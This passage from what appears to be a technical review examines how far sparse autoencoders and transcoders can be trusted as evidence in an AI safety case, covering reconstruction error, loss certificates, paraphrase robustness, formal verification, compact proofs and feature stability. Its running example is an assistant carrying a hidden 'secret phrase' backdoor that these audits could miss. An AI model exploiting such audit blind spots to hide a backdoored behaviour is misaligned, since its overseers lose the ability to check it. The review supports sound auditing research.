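Later layers may depend heavily on a part of the activation that contributes little to its length. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the SAE dropped the small vertical part of the activation, so a later layer that read only that part would receive nothing. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves more generally that two reconstructions can be equally sparse and have the same squared error, yet each can preserve a quantity that the other distorts.

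The error also passes through every layer that follows. If a layer adds $f(h)$ to the residual stream and the SAE has introduced an error $e$, then the error after that layer is

$$e' = e + f(h+e) - f(h).$$

Each layer copies forward the error it receives and adds any change that error causes in its own computation. If each layer increased the error by a fifth, the error would be about six times its original size after 10 layers and 95 times after 25.

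Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, measured how the error introduced by a sparse autoencoder (SAE) grows through the later layers of Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers. They inserted an SAE at one layer at a time and compared the modified model with the original after the same number of further layers. With the SAE at layer 4 or 8, the two diverged noticeably from the start, and the divergence rose sharply within one or two layers, ending above 11 bits. With the SAE at layer 24, 28 or 30, the divergence began low and stayed nearly flat. The number of remaining layers can't fully explain this difference, because it appears within the first layer or two after the SAE. The late SAEs reconstruct the activations better, and their errors are also amplified less afterwards. The choice of layer made much less difference in GPT-2 Small, so this pattern does not hold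 for every model.

Replacing many layers at once is harder still. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that an image model performed close to normally when transcoders replaced its late blocks, but its performance fell when they replaced every block for every part of the image.

### The part that SAEs leave out

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model uses information in the errors of its layer 20 SAEs, so these errors are not harmless noise and need explaining. The researchers split each error into a linear part, which a linear function of the activation can predict, and a nonlinear remainder. They then added each part back to the reconstruction separately and measured how much of the lost performance returned. Both parts restored performance roughly in proportion to their size,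 with the linear part perhaps restoring slightly more.

An SAE that has not learned some concept directions would be expected to leave a linear error, which better training should reduce. There is some evidence that it does. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, SAEs trained on text from a single domain explained about 15–20% more variance than Google's general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, which cut the error in the rest of the activation by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the other models they tested. Their standard SAEs missed between 12% and 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction, so considerable error remains with either method.

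Some of what these methods do capture seems to make no difference to the output. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons in each MLP block and applied a small learned correction to the result. This reconstructed the block's output much less accurately than a transcoder did, yet the model's predictions stayed closer to the original. They conclude that transcoders devote part of their capacity to structure the model does not use. The comparison slightly favours their method, because they trained the correction partly on KL divergence, the measure of how close the predictions stay, while the transcoder was trained only on reconstruction. Even so, the result is another reason not to accept a reconstruction score in place of a behavioural one.

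Researchers who trace circuits often avoid the problem by adding a correction term for each prompt, equal to whatever the transcoder missed. Barez and colleagues point out that the corrected model matches the original exactly only because of these terms. The corrections are reasonable for studying the part that features explain. A match that depends on them would be a poor basis for claiming that the model lacks a mechanism, because the corrections could contain all of a mechanism nobody has discovered.

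### A bound on the original model's loss

All the results so far were measured on a sample. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal wanted a guarantee about text outside the sample, so they derived what they call a certificate, an upper limit on the original model's risk, meaning its average loss over all text of the kind sampled. Every term in this limit except the allowance for sampling comes from running the replacement.

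The loss first needs a maximum, because it can be arbitrarily large when a model gives the next token a probability close to zero. Every prediction is therefore mixed half and half with a uniform guess over the vocabulary. With Llama-3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, this keeps the loss between roughly 1 and 18 bits, a range of width $\Delta = 16.97$ bits. This width equals the loss of a uniform guess because the mixture is half and half.

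The derivation has three steps. The first uses the fact that on any piece of text, the original's loss is at most the replacement's loss plus the absolute difference between them. Averaging over all text gives

$$R(M) \le R(\text{replacement}) + \varepsilon,$$

where $M$ is the original model and $\varepsilon$, the reconstruction-loss gap, is the average of that absolute difference.

The second step restricts the replacement to features that have already turned up. The researchers ran 2.24 million tokens of calibration text through the SAE and put every feature that was active into a pool. The proxy is the replacement model limited to this pool. On new text, it behaves exactly like the full replacement unless the text calls for a feature outside the pool, which happens with probability $\eta$, the support mismatch. When it does happen, the two losses can differ by at most $\Delta$. Therefore

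$$R(M) \le R(\text{proxy}) + \varepsilon + \Delta\eta.$$

Nobody knows the three quantities on the right exactly, so the last step replaces them with measurements on $N$ fresh samples and adds a margin for bad luck. The margins come from Hoeffding's inequality, the bound used earlier for fidelity scores. To be right with probability $1-\delta$ overall, each of the three estimates gets a third of the permitted failure probability, which gives the full certificate:

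$$R(M) \le \hat{R}(\text{proxy}) + \hat{\varepsilon} + \Delta\hat{\eta} + \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2N}}\left(2\sqrt{\ln\tfrac{3}{\delta}} + \sqrt{\ln\tfrac{6}{\delta}}\right).$$

For an SAE at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, with 10,000 samples of web text, the proxy's loss was 6.206 bits, the gap was 0.915 and the mismatch was 0.0029. The first three terms come to

$$6.206 + 0.915 + 16.97 \times 0.0029 \approx 7.17 \text{ bits}.$$

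At 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), the two parts of the sampling term are 0.49 and 0.26, so the certificate is 7.92 bits. It is non-vacuous by Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's definition because it is below the 16.97 bits of a uniform guess.

Taking more samples shrinks the sampling term but does not change the first three terms, so the total cannot fall below the sum of those three. The table lists this minimum for several layers. For comparison, the original model has a loss of 5.29 bits and scores 63.4% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage.

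| Layer | Proxy loss (bits) | Gap (bits) | Top-token agreement | HellaSwag accuracy | Floor (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 1% | 27% | 26.29 |
| 12 | 12.13 | 6.84 | 15% | 31% | 19.32 |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 18% | 40% | 17.05 |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 36% | 44% | 12.52 |
| 24 | 7.90 | 2.61 | 47% | 54% | 10.72 |
| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 67% | 58% | 7.17 |

At layer 16 the floor is 17.05 bits, just above the value for a uniform guess, so no number of test samples can produce a non-vacuous certificate. More calibration text might make one possible by reducing the mismatch term, which contributes 0.88 bits at this layer. Without that term, the floor would be 16.17 bits. At layer 30, increasing the calibration text from 0.28 million to 2.24 million tokens cut the mismatch from 25% to 0.3%.

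### What the certificate is worth

That near miss at layer 16 shows that the test is lenient. A replacement that picks the same top token as the original 18% of the time would pass with slightly better calibration. Layer 20 does pass, although its replacement adds 3.45 bits per token, so on geometric average it gives the actual next token about an eleventh of the probability that the original does.

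The proxy's loss is about one gap higher than the original's, and the derivation adds the gap again, so the floor is roughly the original's loss plus twice the gap. Ignoring the mismatch, the floor stays below 16.97 bits as long as the gap is less than $(16.97 - 5.29)/2 = 5.84$ bits. A very poor replacement could meet that condition. Even at layer 30, the best layer tested, the replacement picks a different top token a third of the time.

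The certificate is also a roundabout way to bound the original model's loss. Anyone who can run the model can measure that loss directly and apply Hoeffding's inequality once. With the same 10,000 samples, this gives a bound of about 5.5 bits, compared with the certificate's 7.92.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal make this comparison themselves, and reply that the direct bound bypasses the SAE, so it gives no information about whether the SAE preserves the model's behaviour. Their certificate is meant to show whether the SAE's version retains enough information to support conclusions about the original. They use "faithfulness" only in this sense, and make no claim about whether the features have understandable meanings or cause the behaviour.

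The reply is fair, but the gap is a better measure than the certificate of how well the SAE preserves behaviour. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the gap alone shows, with 95% confidence, that the average absolute difference in loss at layer 30 is at most $0.915 + 0.208 \approx 1.12$ bits per token. A reviewer can compare that figure with a limit agreed in advance, whereas no company would accept "better than a uniform guess" as a standard for the assistant itself.

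The test conditions may explain some of the poor results. The research group EleutherAI trained the Llama SAE to use 192 features per token, but Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal limited it to 64 to match their other SAEs. They also used sequences of only 32 tokens, far shorter than a typical conversation with an assistant. The guarantee covers new text from the same source, but not deliberately altered inputs, which need a different kind of bound.

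### Results on other models

In the same study, an SAE in the middle of GPT-2 Small added 0.20 bits to the loss and one in Gemma-2B added 0.47, compared with 0.91 for the best Llama layer. The SAEs, layers and training methods differed as well as the model sizes, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal warn against concluding that larger models are harder to replace.

Agreement can be very high. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) describes a medical model with 2.23 million parameters that predicts diagnoses from a patient's history. SAEs explained more than 99.7% of the variance at each of its two layers, and the replacements kept over 98% of the top predictions. But the model has a vocabulary of only 1,133 tokens and is thousands of times smaller than Llama-3-8B.

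*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports high scores on larger models, but from a narrow test. Transcoder replacements for Qwen-3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters agreed with the originals on 97–99% of top tokens, with an average KL divergence below 0.003. The researchers compared the models at one token position in each prompt, using 50 templated prompts for each of three memory tasks. In one task, the model only had to choose between adding, updating, deleting and doing nothing. The paper's method for tracing circuits also adds a correction term for each input. If the tested replacements included this term, the agreement is weak evidence that the transcoders themselves preserve the model's behaviour.

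Results are worse on varied text. Barez and colleagues report that when a cross-layer transcoder replaces all of a model's MLP blocks, the modified model's top token matches the original's on only about 50% of prompts from the Pile, a large and mixed collection of text. A replacement may be excellent for one narrow task and bad in general, so a safety case has to report faithfulness on the inputs its claim is about.

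For some of the largest open dictionaries, a company would have to measure for itself how well the features preserve the model's behaviour. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for models of up to 35 billion parameters, but its account of their training doesn't report added loss or KL divergence. The team filtered out activations with extreme values during training. When Delisle and Tan tested these SAEs with such activations included, the typical share of variance missed was about 99 times larger outside the dominant direction than overall. Leaving out roughly the most extreme 0.8% of activations made the two shares almost equal. Anyone using these SAEs in a replacement model therefore has to decide how to handle the activations excluded from training.

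### Rare features and particular tasks

All the output measures above are averages, so they can hide the loss of rare features. In one check at layer 30, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal removed every feature that had appeared fewer than 50 times in the calibration text. This removed more than 13% of the dictionary, and about 89% of the test samples needed at least one of the missing features. Yet the proxy's average loss rose only from 6.2064 to 6.2065 bits. When a feature is missing, the next strongest takes its place, which is apparently good enough for ordinary text. The removed features could well include one for nerve-agent synthesis, and the average loss would not reveal its absence.

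The certificate rose to 22.9 bits because it assigns the maximum penalty to every sample that needs a missing feature. A rise can therefore indicate that the pool is incomplete, but it doesn't show whether the omission is harmless or dangerous. The certificate also doesn't account for concepts that the SAE never learned.

Choosing between SAEs by average KL divergence can also favour the one that preserves a particular ability less well. Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 Small, each made up of a standard SAE and one with an extra training objective meant to preserve more of the information in the activations. On ordinary web text, the replacements built from the second kind had slightly lower KL divergence in all three pairs. On prompts that require the model to work out which of two people a sentence refers to, they were 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points less accurate.

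The maker of the chat assistant would do better to test the replacement on the requests its safety case is about. It could run the prompts the chemists used when they tried to get help with a nerve agent through both the original model and the replacement, and count how often only one of them refuses. If 3,000 independent prompts produced no disagreement, the company could be 95% confident that the true disagreement rate on prompts of that kind was below 0.1%. The company can't run this test for the secret phrase, because nobody has a prompt that contains it.

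## Whether the explanation holds when the input changes slightly

Input robustness means that the active features stay the same when the input changes in ways that should not matter. Suppose the company's evidence is a feature that is active on requests for help with a nerve agent. A user whose request fails will reword it, so the feature should stay active when the user replaces a word with a synonym.

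Robustness is a different property from predictive faithfulness. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives an extreme example of an SAE with offsets so large that the same harmless features are active on every input. This SAE is perfectly robust, but its features carry no information about the input. An SAE could also reproduce the model's outputs almost exactly and still give very different lists of features for two paraphrases of the same request.

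### Ordinary rewording

Researchers often compare two lists of features with the Jaccard index, the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Two sets of 20 features that share 10 contain 30 different features between them, so their score is $10/30 \approx 0.33$. If they share 15, their score is $15/25 = 0.6$. A score of 0.33 therefore means that half the features in each set are also in the other.

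Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, had a language model write 50 versions of each sentence, each with one word replaced by a synonym. On average, 66% to 73% of the strongest features stayed the same, depending on the model (a Jaccard index of roughly 0.5 to 0.6). But none of the features they tracked individually, which included the most active ones, switched on or off, so the changes were probably among weaker features.

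How often a feature is active also affects whether it stays active when the wording changes. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability that a feature active on a text is still active on a paraphrase of it. In TopK SAEs for GPT-2, this was above 95% for common features. For rare ones it was 64.5% when the SAE kept 32 features per token and 49.7% when it kept 128. Rare features tend to rank just above the TopK cutoff, where a slight change in wording can move another feature ahead of them. The features closest to the cutoff became inactive 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it.

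Keeping more features per token reduced the reconstruction error, so a developer who chooses an SAE by its reconstruction score may pick one whose rare features are less robust. Huang and colleagues recovered 8.83 percentage points by training the SAE to keep a text's features ranked above competing features on paraphrases. But they defined rare features as those active on 0.5% to 5% of activations and left anything rarer out of the averages, which would almost certainly exclude a nerve-agent feature.

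Paraphrases are also a fairly mild test. In an earlier study, *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), a language model wrote new texts similar to those on which a feature was active. Some features that looked easy to interpret stayed inactive on many of the new texts. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that adding context or a wrapper around a prompt changes the active features more than altering punctuation or single words does. A company should therefore test its alarm on requests embedded in stories or long documents as well as on rewordings.

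### The worst case near a sentence

An average over ordinary rewordings gives little assurance if users are looking for the worst one. Ladner and Althoff searched for bad cases in SAEs and transcoders for five open-weight models: OpenAI's GPT-2, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, and a small Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek's R1. They collected 1,000 sentences, each containing a target word with several meanings, and kept 200 for testing. They paraphrased the sentences at three levels. A minor paraphrase replaces one word with a synonym, a medium one replaces every content word before the target, and a major one is a language model's rewrite that keeps the target word.

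At each layer, they recorded the activation at the target word for every paraphrase and defined a box that spans the lowest to the highest recorded value of each number in the activation. They searched this box for the activation whose 20 strongest features overlapped least with those of the original sentence. The table gives the Jaccard index at the worst layer for two of the models.

| Model and method | Minor | Medium | Major |
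|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SAE | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SAE | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

For GPT-2's SAE, a score of 0.27 means eight or nine of the 20 features remained, and 0.05 means about two did. In Gemma's SAE, about 15 remained under minor paraphrases and about 10 under major ones. The transcoder scored higher than the SAE in GPT-2 and lower in Gemma 2 2B, so neither method is generally more robust.

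These scores are for points in the box, and a point in the box need not be the activation of any sentence. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and two paraphrases produce $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The box around them also contains $(1,0)$, which neither paraphrase produced and perhaps no sentence could. GPT-2's activations have 768 numbers, so the box can contain far more such combinations. The paper's opening example, in which every biology feature drops out of the top eight for a request about culturing a sample, is also a point found by search. Rewording alone therefore probably lowers the overlap less than the table suggests. But a search can miss the worst point, so the lowest overlap in the box may be lower than the table shows.

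### Proving a limit on the error

To rule out anything worse than what a search has found, researchers need a formal verifier, a program that calculates with a whole set of inputs at once. Ladner and Althoff used one to limit the difference between an SAE's reconstruction and the original activation. They call an SAE $\delta$-equivalent to the model on a set $\mathcal{H}$ of activations if

$$\lVert h - \text{SAE}(h) \rVert_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \text{ in } \mathcal{H}.$$

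The left side is the largest error in any single entry of the activation. For a transcoder, the error is the difference between its output and the output of the MLP block it replaces.

The two-dimensional SAE from earlier shows how the calculation works. Its input was $x = (3, 0.5)$, and only the feature $f_1 = (1,0)$ was active. If each input number can vary by up to 0.1, the value before the ReLU ranges from 2.6 to 2.8 for $f_1$, from −1.84 to −1.56 for $f_2$, and from −2.64 to −2.36 for $f_3$. Only the range for $f_1$ is above zero, so $f_1$ is the only active feature for every input in this box. The reconstruction is $(x_1 - 0.3, 0)$ and the error is $(0.3, x_2)$. Since $x_2$ is at most 0.6, the SAE is 0.6-equivalent to the model on this box, and 0.6 is the smallest $\delta$ for which this holds.

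In a real SAE, the ranges of many features cross zero, so the verifier replaces the bend in the ReLU with a straight line plus a margin wide enough to contain the true values. These margins make the proved limit larger than the worst error that can occur. A search gives a lower limit, because $\delta$ must be at least as large as the error at any point the search finds. The smallest valid $\delta$ lies between the largest error found and the proved limit.

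The verifier can also guarantee that a feature stays in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest possible value. The number of features guaranteed this way sets a lower limit on the overlap, whereas the scores in the table are upper limits on the worst overlap.

For GPT-2's SAE at layer 1, the typical proved limit was below 1. Both the limit and the errors that the search found rose in later layers, so the rise is not due only to a weakness in the verifier. Ladner and Althoff conclude that the later SAEs are arguably too unfaithful to interpret. But $\delta$ is measured in the raw units of the activation, so if activations grow as layers add to the residual stream, some of the rise may not be a loss of relative accuracy.

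### Training for verification

Ladner and Althoff then retrained GPT-2's layer-6 SAE with an extra loss term that penalises the size of the error set over the whole box. This cut the proved limit by about 90%. The number of active features per sentence also fell from 74 to 14, but the retrained SAE reconstructed the original sentences slightly less accurately.

Yet the verifier could guarantee only that two or three of the top 20 features would stay in the top 20, a Jaccard index of at most 0.08. This comparison is awkward because the top 20 for an SAE with about 14 active features must include about six inactive ones.

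Part of the difficulty is that a feature combines many numbers. In the test set, the median box extended 0.69 in each direction. If a feature of length 1 gives equal weight to all 768 numbers, moving each by 0.69 in the least favourable direction changes the feature's strength by

$$0.69 \times \sqrt{768} \approx 19.$$

The verifier has to allow for this even if no paraphrase moves all the numbers that way at once. A set tighter than a box would exclude many of these combinations but would be harder to calculate with.

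Retraining also has a drawback when the input changes very little. In a separate test, Ladner and Althoff used the same size of box for every sentence. With a radius of 0.1, retraining reduced the median limit from 320 to 95, but with a radius of 0.01 it raised the limit from 11 to 30. A developer would have to decide which changes matter before choosing how to train the SAE.

### Whether the model changed too

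The features may change because the model's computation has changed. In that case, a faithful SAE should show different features, and the instability comes from the model. Ladner and Althoff raise this possibility themselves and report that GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction on 21% of minor paraphrases.

This figure doesn't show how much of the lost overlap is due to the model. A prediction can flip with very little change inside the model if two words were almost equally likely, and it can stay the same while much of the computation changes. The 21% also comes from actual paraphrases, while the overlap scores come from the worst points in a box.

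Li and colleagues tested the objection more directly. They trained linear probes on the model's own activations to detect one broad concept per dataset, such as whether a prompt was harmful. They applied these probes to prompts with small changes chosen to disturb the SAE's features. Across three models and four datasets, the share of cases the probes missed rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points. The concept was therefore still present in the activations, even though the SAE's description of them had shifted.

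That result is good evidence that the SAE causes part of the instability. It is weaker evidence that the model's computation stayed the same, because a probe for harmfulness can't detect a change in finer details. Some features also track particular words, and should change when the words do. The result also doesn't prove that probes are hard to fool, since the researchers chose the changes to disturb the SAE, not the probes.

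How much the objection matters depends on the claim. If the company claims that refusals depend on the purpose of a request, it needs to know whether the model or the SAE changed. If it claims that a feature will trigger an alarm, a missed request is a failure whichever one changed.

### What the verifier cannot yet cover

Each of Ladner and Althoff's guarantees applies to one layer and one box of activations. None covers a set of sentences as it passes through the whole model. Ladner and Althoff propose to achieve this block by block, by proving that every possible output of one block lies inside the box already verified for the next. The boxes are currently too small for this. The one for GPT-2's layer-6 SAE would have to be about five times larger, and larger boxes give weaker limits.

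Checking a single layer remains practical with a large SAE. For a Llama 3.2 1B SAE with 131,072 features, the verifier typically needed about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop. But for major paraphrases at layer 1, it could not determine whether the SAE would keep each of 131,037 features. It could still bound the reconstruction error, but it gave almost no guarantee about the explanation an auditor would read.

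Researchers have also verified circuits directly, without an SAE. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) runs a circuit and the full network on the same input and proves that the two outputs stay within a set tolerance of each other for every input in a small region. Circuits checked only on samples stopped agreeing with the network when the input changed very slightly. The experiments used small image models.

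### Compact proofs

The guarantees so far cover only inputs close to a known one. A secret phrase may be nowhere near any input the company has tried, so ruling it out requires a proof that covers every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether understanding a network's mechanism could make such a proof possible with less computation.

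In one study, researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention layer and no MLP, to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are $64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$ possible inputs. Running a model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across the models, but this is impossible for a model with realistic inputs because there are too many to test.

The model gives more attention to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so the number 12 receives roughly 12 times as much attention as the number 10. Using the structure of the network, Gross and colleagues proved that a model is right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler sequences, which keep the largest and last numbers and contain at most one other, so they had to check only the simpler sequences. Further proofs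 replaced parts of the calculation with approximations based on the model's attention and copying mechanism.

| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check simpler sequences | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

Checking only the simpler sequences takes about four million times fewer operations than running every input. Proofs that need less computation give weaker guarantees because they assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. The proof therefore also tests the explanation, because an inaccurate account of the mechanism gives a poor bound.

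A model with a high proved accuracy can still have a secret phrase that triggers a forbidden answer. A bound of 95.3% allows the model to be wrong on nearly 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and the secret phrase could be one of them. To rule this out, the company would have to prove that the model never gives the forbidden answer, which requires a precise mathematical definition of that answer. For a chat assistant, "useful help with a nerve agent" has no such definition.

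### Larger networks and looser bounds

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) later extended compact proofs to another kind of small network, one that combines permutations. Two earlier papers had given conflicting explanations of how these networks work, and neither explanation led to a useful bound. The paper's more complete explanation gave a proof that ran three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy, but only for 45% of the networks.

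In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied an MLP, the part that the first study left out. Their network added two numbers and returned the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. They found that the MLP's neurons approximate an integral, much as a row of rectangles approximates the area under a curve. This let them bound the MLP's error in time proportional to the number of parameters, without running the network on every pair of numbers.

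In these studies, people had to work out each mechanism by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to build the proof automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that uses one set of features to reconstruct several layers at once. If $\varepsilon_l$ limits the error at layer $l$, then

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + t_l,$$

where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can stretch a difference between two activations, and $t_l$ is the new error from describing that layer's step with features. The limit therefore compounds from layer to layer, as reconstruction errors do.

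For TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, the bounds were informative within a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole model. Much of the new error comes from several features acting on the same neuron, so the researchers trained crosscoders to concentrate each neuron's input on one feature. That feature's average share of the input rose from 30% to 80%, while the reconstruction loss rose by only about 20%. As with the retrained SAE, designing the explanation with a proof in mind helped, but not enough to cover the full model.

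The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the first study of compact proofs, thinks that provable guarantees are unworkable for large networks. A proof has to allow for every way small errors might combine, even if they would nearly always cancel out. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* instead proposes estimates that assume the errors have no hidden pattern until someone points one out. For the network that finds the largest of four numbers, ARC's estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were. But a secret phrase may be a pattern that nobody has pointed out, so the estimate's reliability depends on how well people have searched for such patterns.

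ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents a method for estimating the probability of rare events from a network's weights, without running the network. The method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling could measure with similar computation, with a relative error below 30%. This would be valuable for a behaviour that appears once in a million conversations. So far the method works only on untrained networks with random weights, and ARC is trying to extend it to trained ones.

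## Whether the same features appear when extraction is repeated

Stability means that the same features reappear when someone repeats the extraction, for example with a different random seed (the number that determines an SAE's starting weights). Suppose the company that makes the chat assistant reports a feature for requests about nerve agents, and a regulator asks a second team to check. The team trains its own SAE on the same model and finds no such feature. The regulator can't tell whether the company's finding reflects the assistant itself or just one SAE training run.

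Outsiders can't always repeat the training, because the developer may have used private data such as customers' conversations. *Position* argues that a feature then deserves more trust if it appeared in several of the developer's own runs. Stable features also save work, because researchers can carry labels over from one SAE to the next.

### Matching features between two runs

An SAE's features come in no particular order, so feature 12 in one run may correspond to feature 9,000 in another. Researchers therefore match features by comparing their directions. The cosine similarity of two features is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The table gives invented similarities between three features from run A and three from run B.

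| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.40 |

Researchers commonly count two features as the same if their similarity is at least 0.7. The simplest rule compares each feature in A with the closest one in B. The highest similarities for the three features in A are 0.95, 0.72 and 0.66, so two of them pass. However, this rule matches both A2 and A3 to B2.

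One-to-one matching gives each feature its own partner and chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm finds efficiently. Pairing A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3 gives a total of 2.07. Keeping A1 with B1 but pairing A2 with B3 and A3 with B2 gives $0.95 + 0.68 + 0.66 = 2.29$, the highest of the six possible totals. Only A1 passes under this pairing. Switching to one-to-one matching therefore halves the share of stable features, although the average similarity only falls from 0.78 to 0.76.

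The two rules rarely disagree this much in real dictionaries. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) got almost the same set of matched features from both rules, with a Jaccard index of 0.98. The similarity threshold of 0.7 deserves more attention because it allows an angle of about 46 degrees between matched features, so two features that count as the same can respond quite differently to some inputs. The threshold is still far above chance, since two random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions almost always have a similarity below 0.2.

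### How many features reappear

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) uses a strict test for whether two SAEs share a feature. In most current SAEs, each feature has an encoder direction, which helps determine when the feature is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose matched features one-to-one between SAEs, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

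"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" compares two TopK sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 32,768 features each, trained on an MLP block of Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same text in the same order, and only the random seed differed. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia block. On average, about 35% of the features in one run had no counterpart in any of the other eight, so a ninth run would add more than 11,000 features that the first eight had missed. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its assigned partner in another run had a similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to fragments of words, often in other languages.

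Variation between runs is a serious problem for a claim that a network lacks a feature when the claim is based on a single dictionary. If a feature appears in 5% of runs, it takes 59 independent runs to have a 95% chance of finding it at least once.

Gerasimov and colleagues estimated how often individual features reappear when an SAE is retrained. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, took one as the reference, and counted how many of the other 95 contained a match for each of its features. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable. On average, a feature reappeared in about three quarters of the runs, so a second team that trained its own SAE in the same way would have about a one-in-four chance of not finding a feature chosen at random from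 the first.

The stable features carried most of the useful information. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random sets of features and measured the effect on the reconstruction and on the model's loss. Stable features are active more than twice as often, so to compensate they switched off four unstable features for every stable one, and the unstable features still had much less effect. Unstable features also tended to respond to the surface form of the text. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of them, compared with 11% of stable features.

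These results are reassuring for claims about typical behaviour, but they are averages, so they provide little evidence about whether a feature for nerve agents is stable. Such a feature would be rare, and rare features are more often unstable.

### Predicting stability from one run

Training dozens of SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could predict from a single run which features would reappear (*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*). They trained three SAEs with 8,192 features each on Pythia-70M for each of three values of $k$, the number of features active per token. They called a feature stable if it had a match in both of the other runs.

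| Features active per token | Stable features | Predictor's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64% | 0.868 |
| 128 | 56% | 0.863 |
| 256 | 3% | 0.708 |

With $k = 256$, 69% of the features were never active. These inactive features explain only part of the collapse, because just 16% of the active features were stable.

The predictor combines six statistics that take little compute to calculate. Averaged over the three runs with $k = 64$, its AUROC was 0.869, compared with 0.610 for activation frequency alone. The best single statistic was neighbour crowding, the average similarity between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, which scored 0.816. Features in crowded regions were more stable, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. They suggest that crowded regions may represent important concepts for which every run produces features.

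A crowded feature might also pass the threshold because it has many possible partners nearby. Lim and colleagues checked for this by comparing when the matched features were active. The median correlation was 0.90 for the best match and at most 0.03 for the second-best, so the matches seem genuine.

The predictor is less useful for safety than one would expect from its AUROC. Lim and colleagues left out features that matched in one of the other runs but not both, which are probably the hardest to predict. They also left out any feature active fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, a cutoff that would almost certainly exclude a feature for nerve agents. Every run also used the training text in the same order, which probably made the features easier to match than features from a separate team would be.

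Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, got very different results from the same layer of the same model. Their ordinary TopK SAEs, with 16,384 features, shared under 2% of those features. They used Paulo and Belrose's strict standard, while Lim and colleagues compared only decoder directions. But even by decoder similarity alone, fewer than 10% of Jedryszek and Crook's features had a match. The dictionary sizes and training set-ups also differed, and it is unclear which difference matters most. A reviewer would need all these details to interpret a stability figure.

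The features an SAE learns also depend on how much data it is trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that SAEs trained on a hundredth of the usual data scored well but had not learned the same features as fully trained ones. In one type of SAE for Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the features matched, rising to 29% with a tenth of the data. A developer who stops training when the reconstruction looks good may therefore stop long before the features stabilize.

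### Why runs disagree

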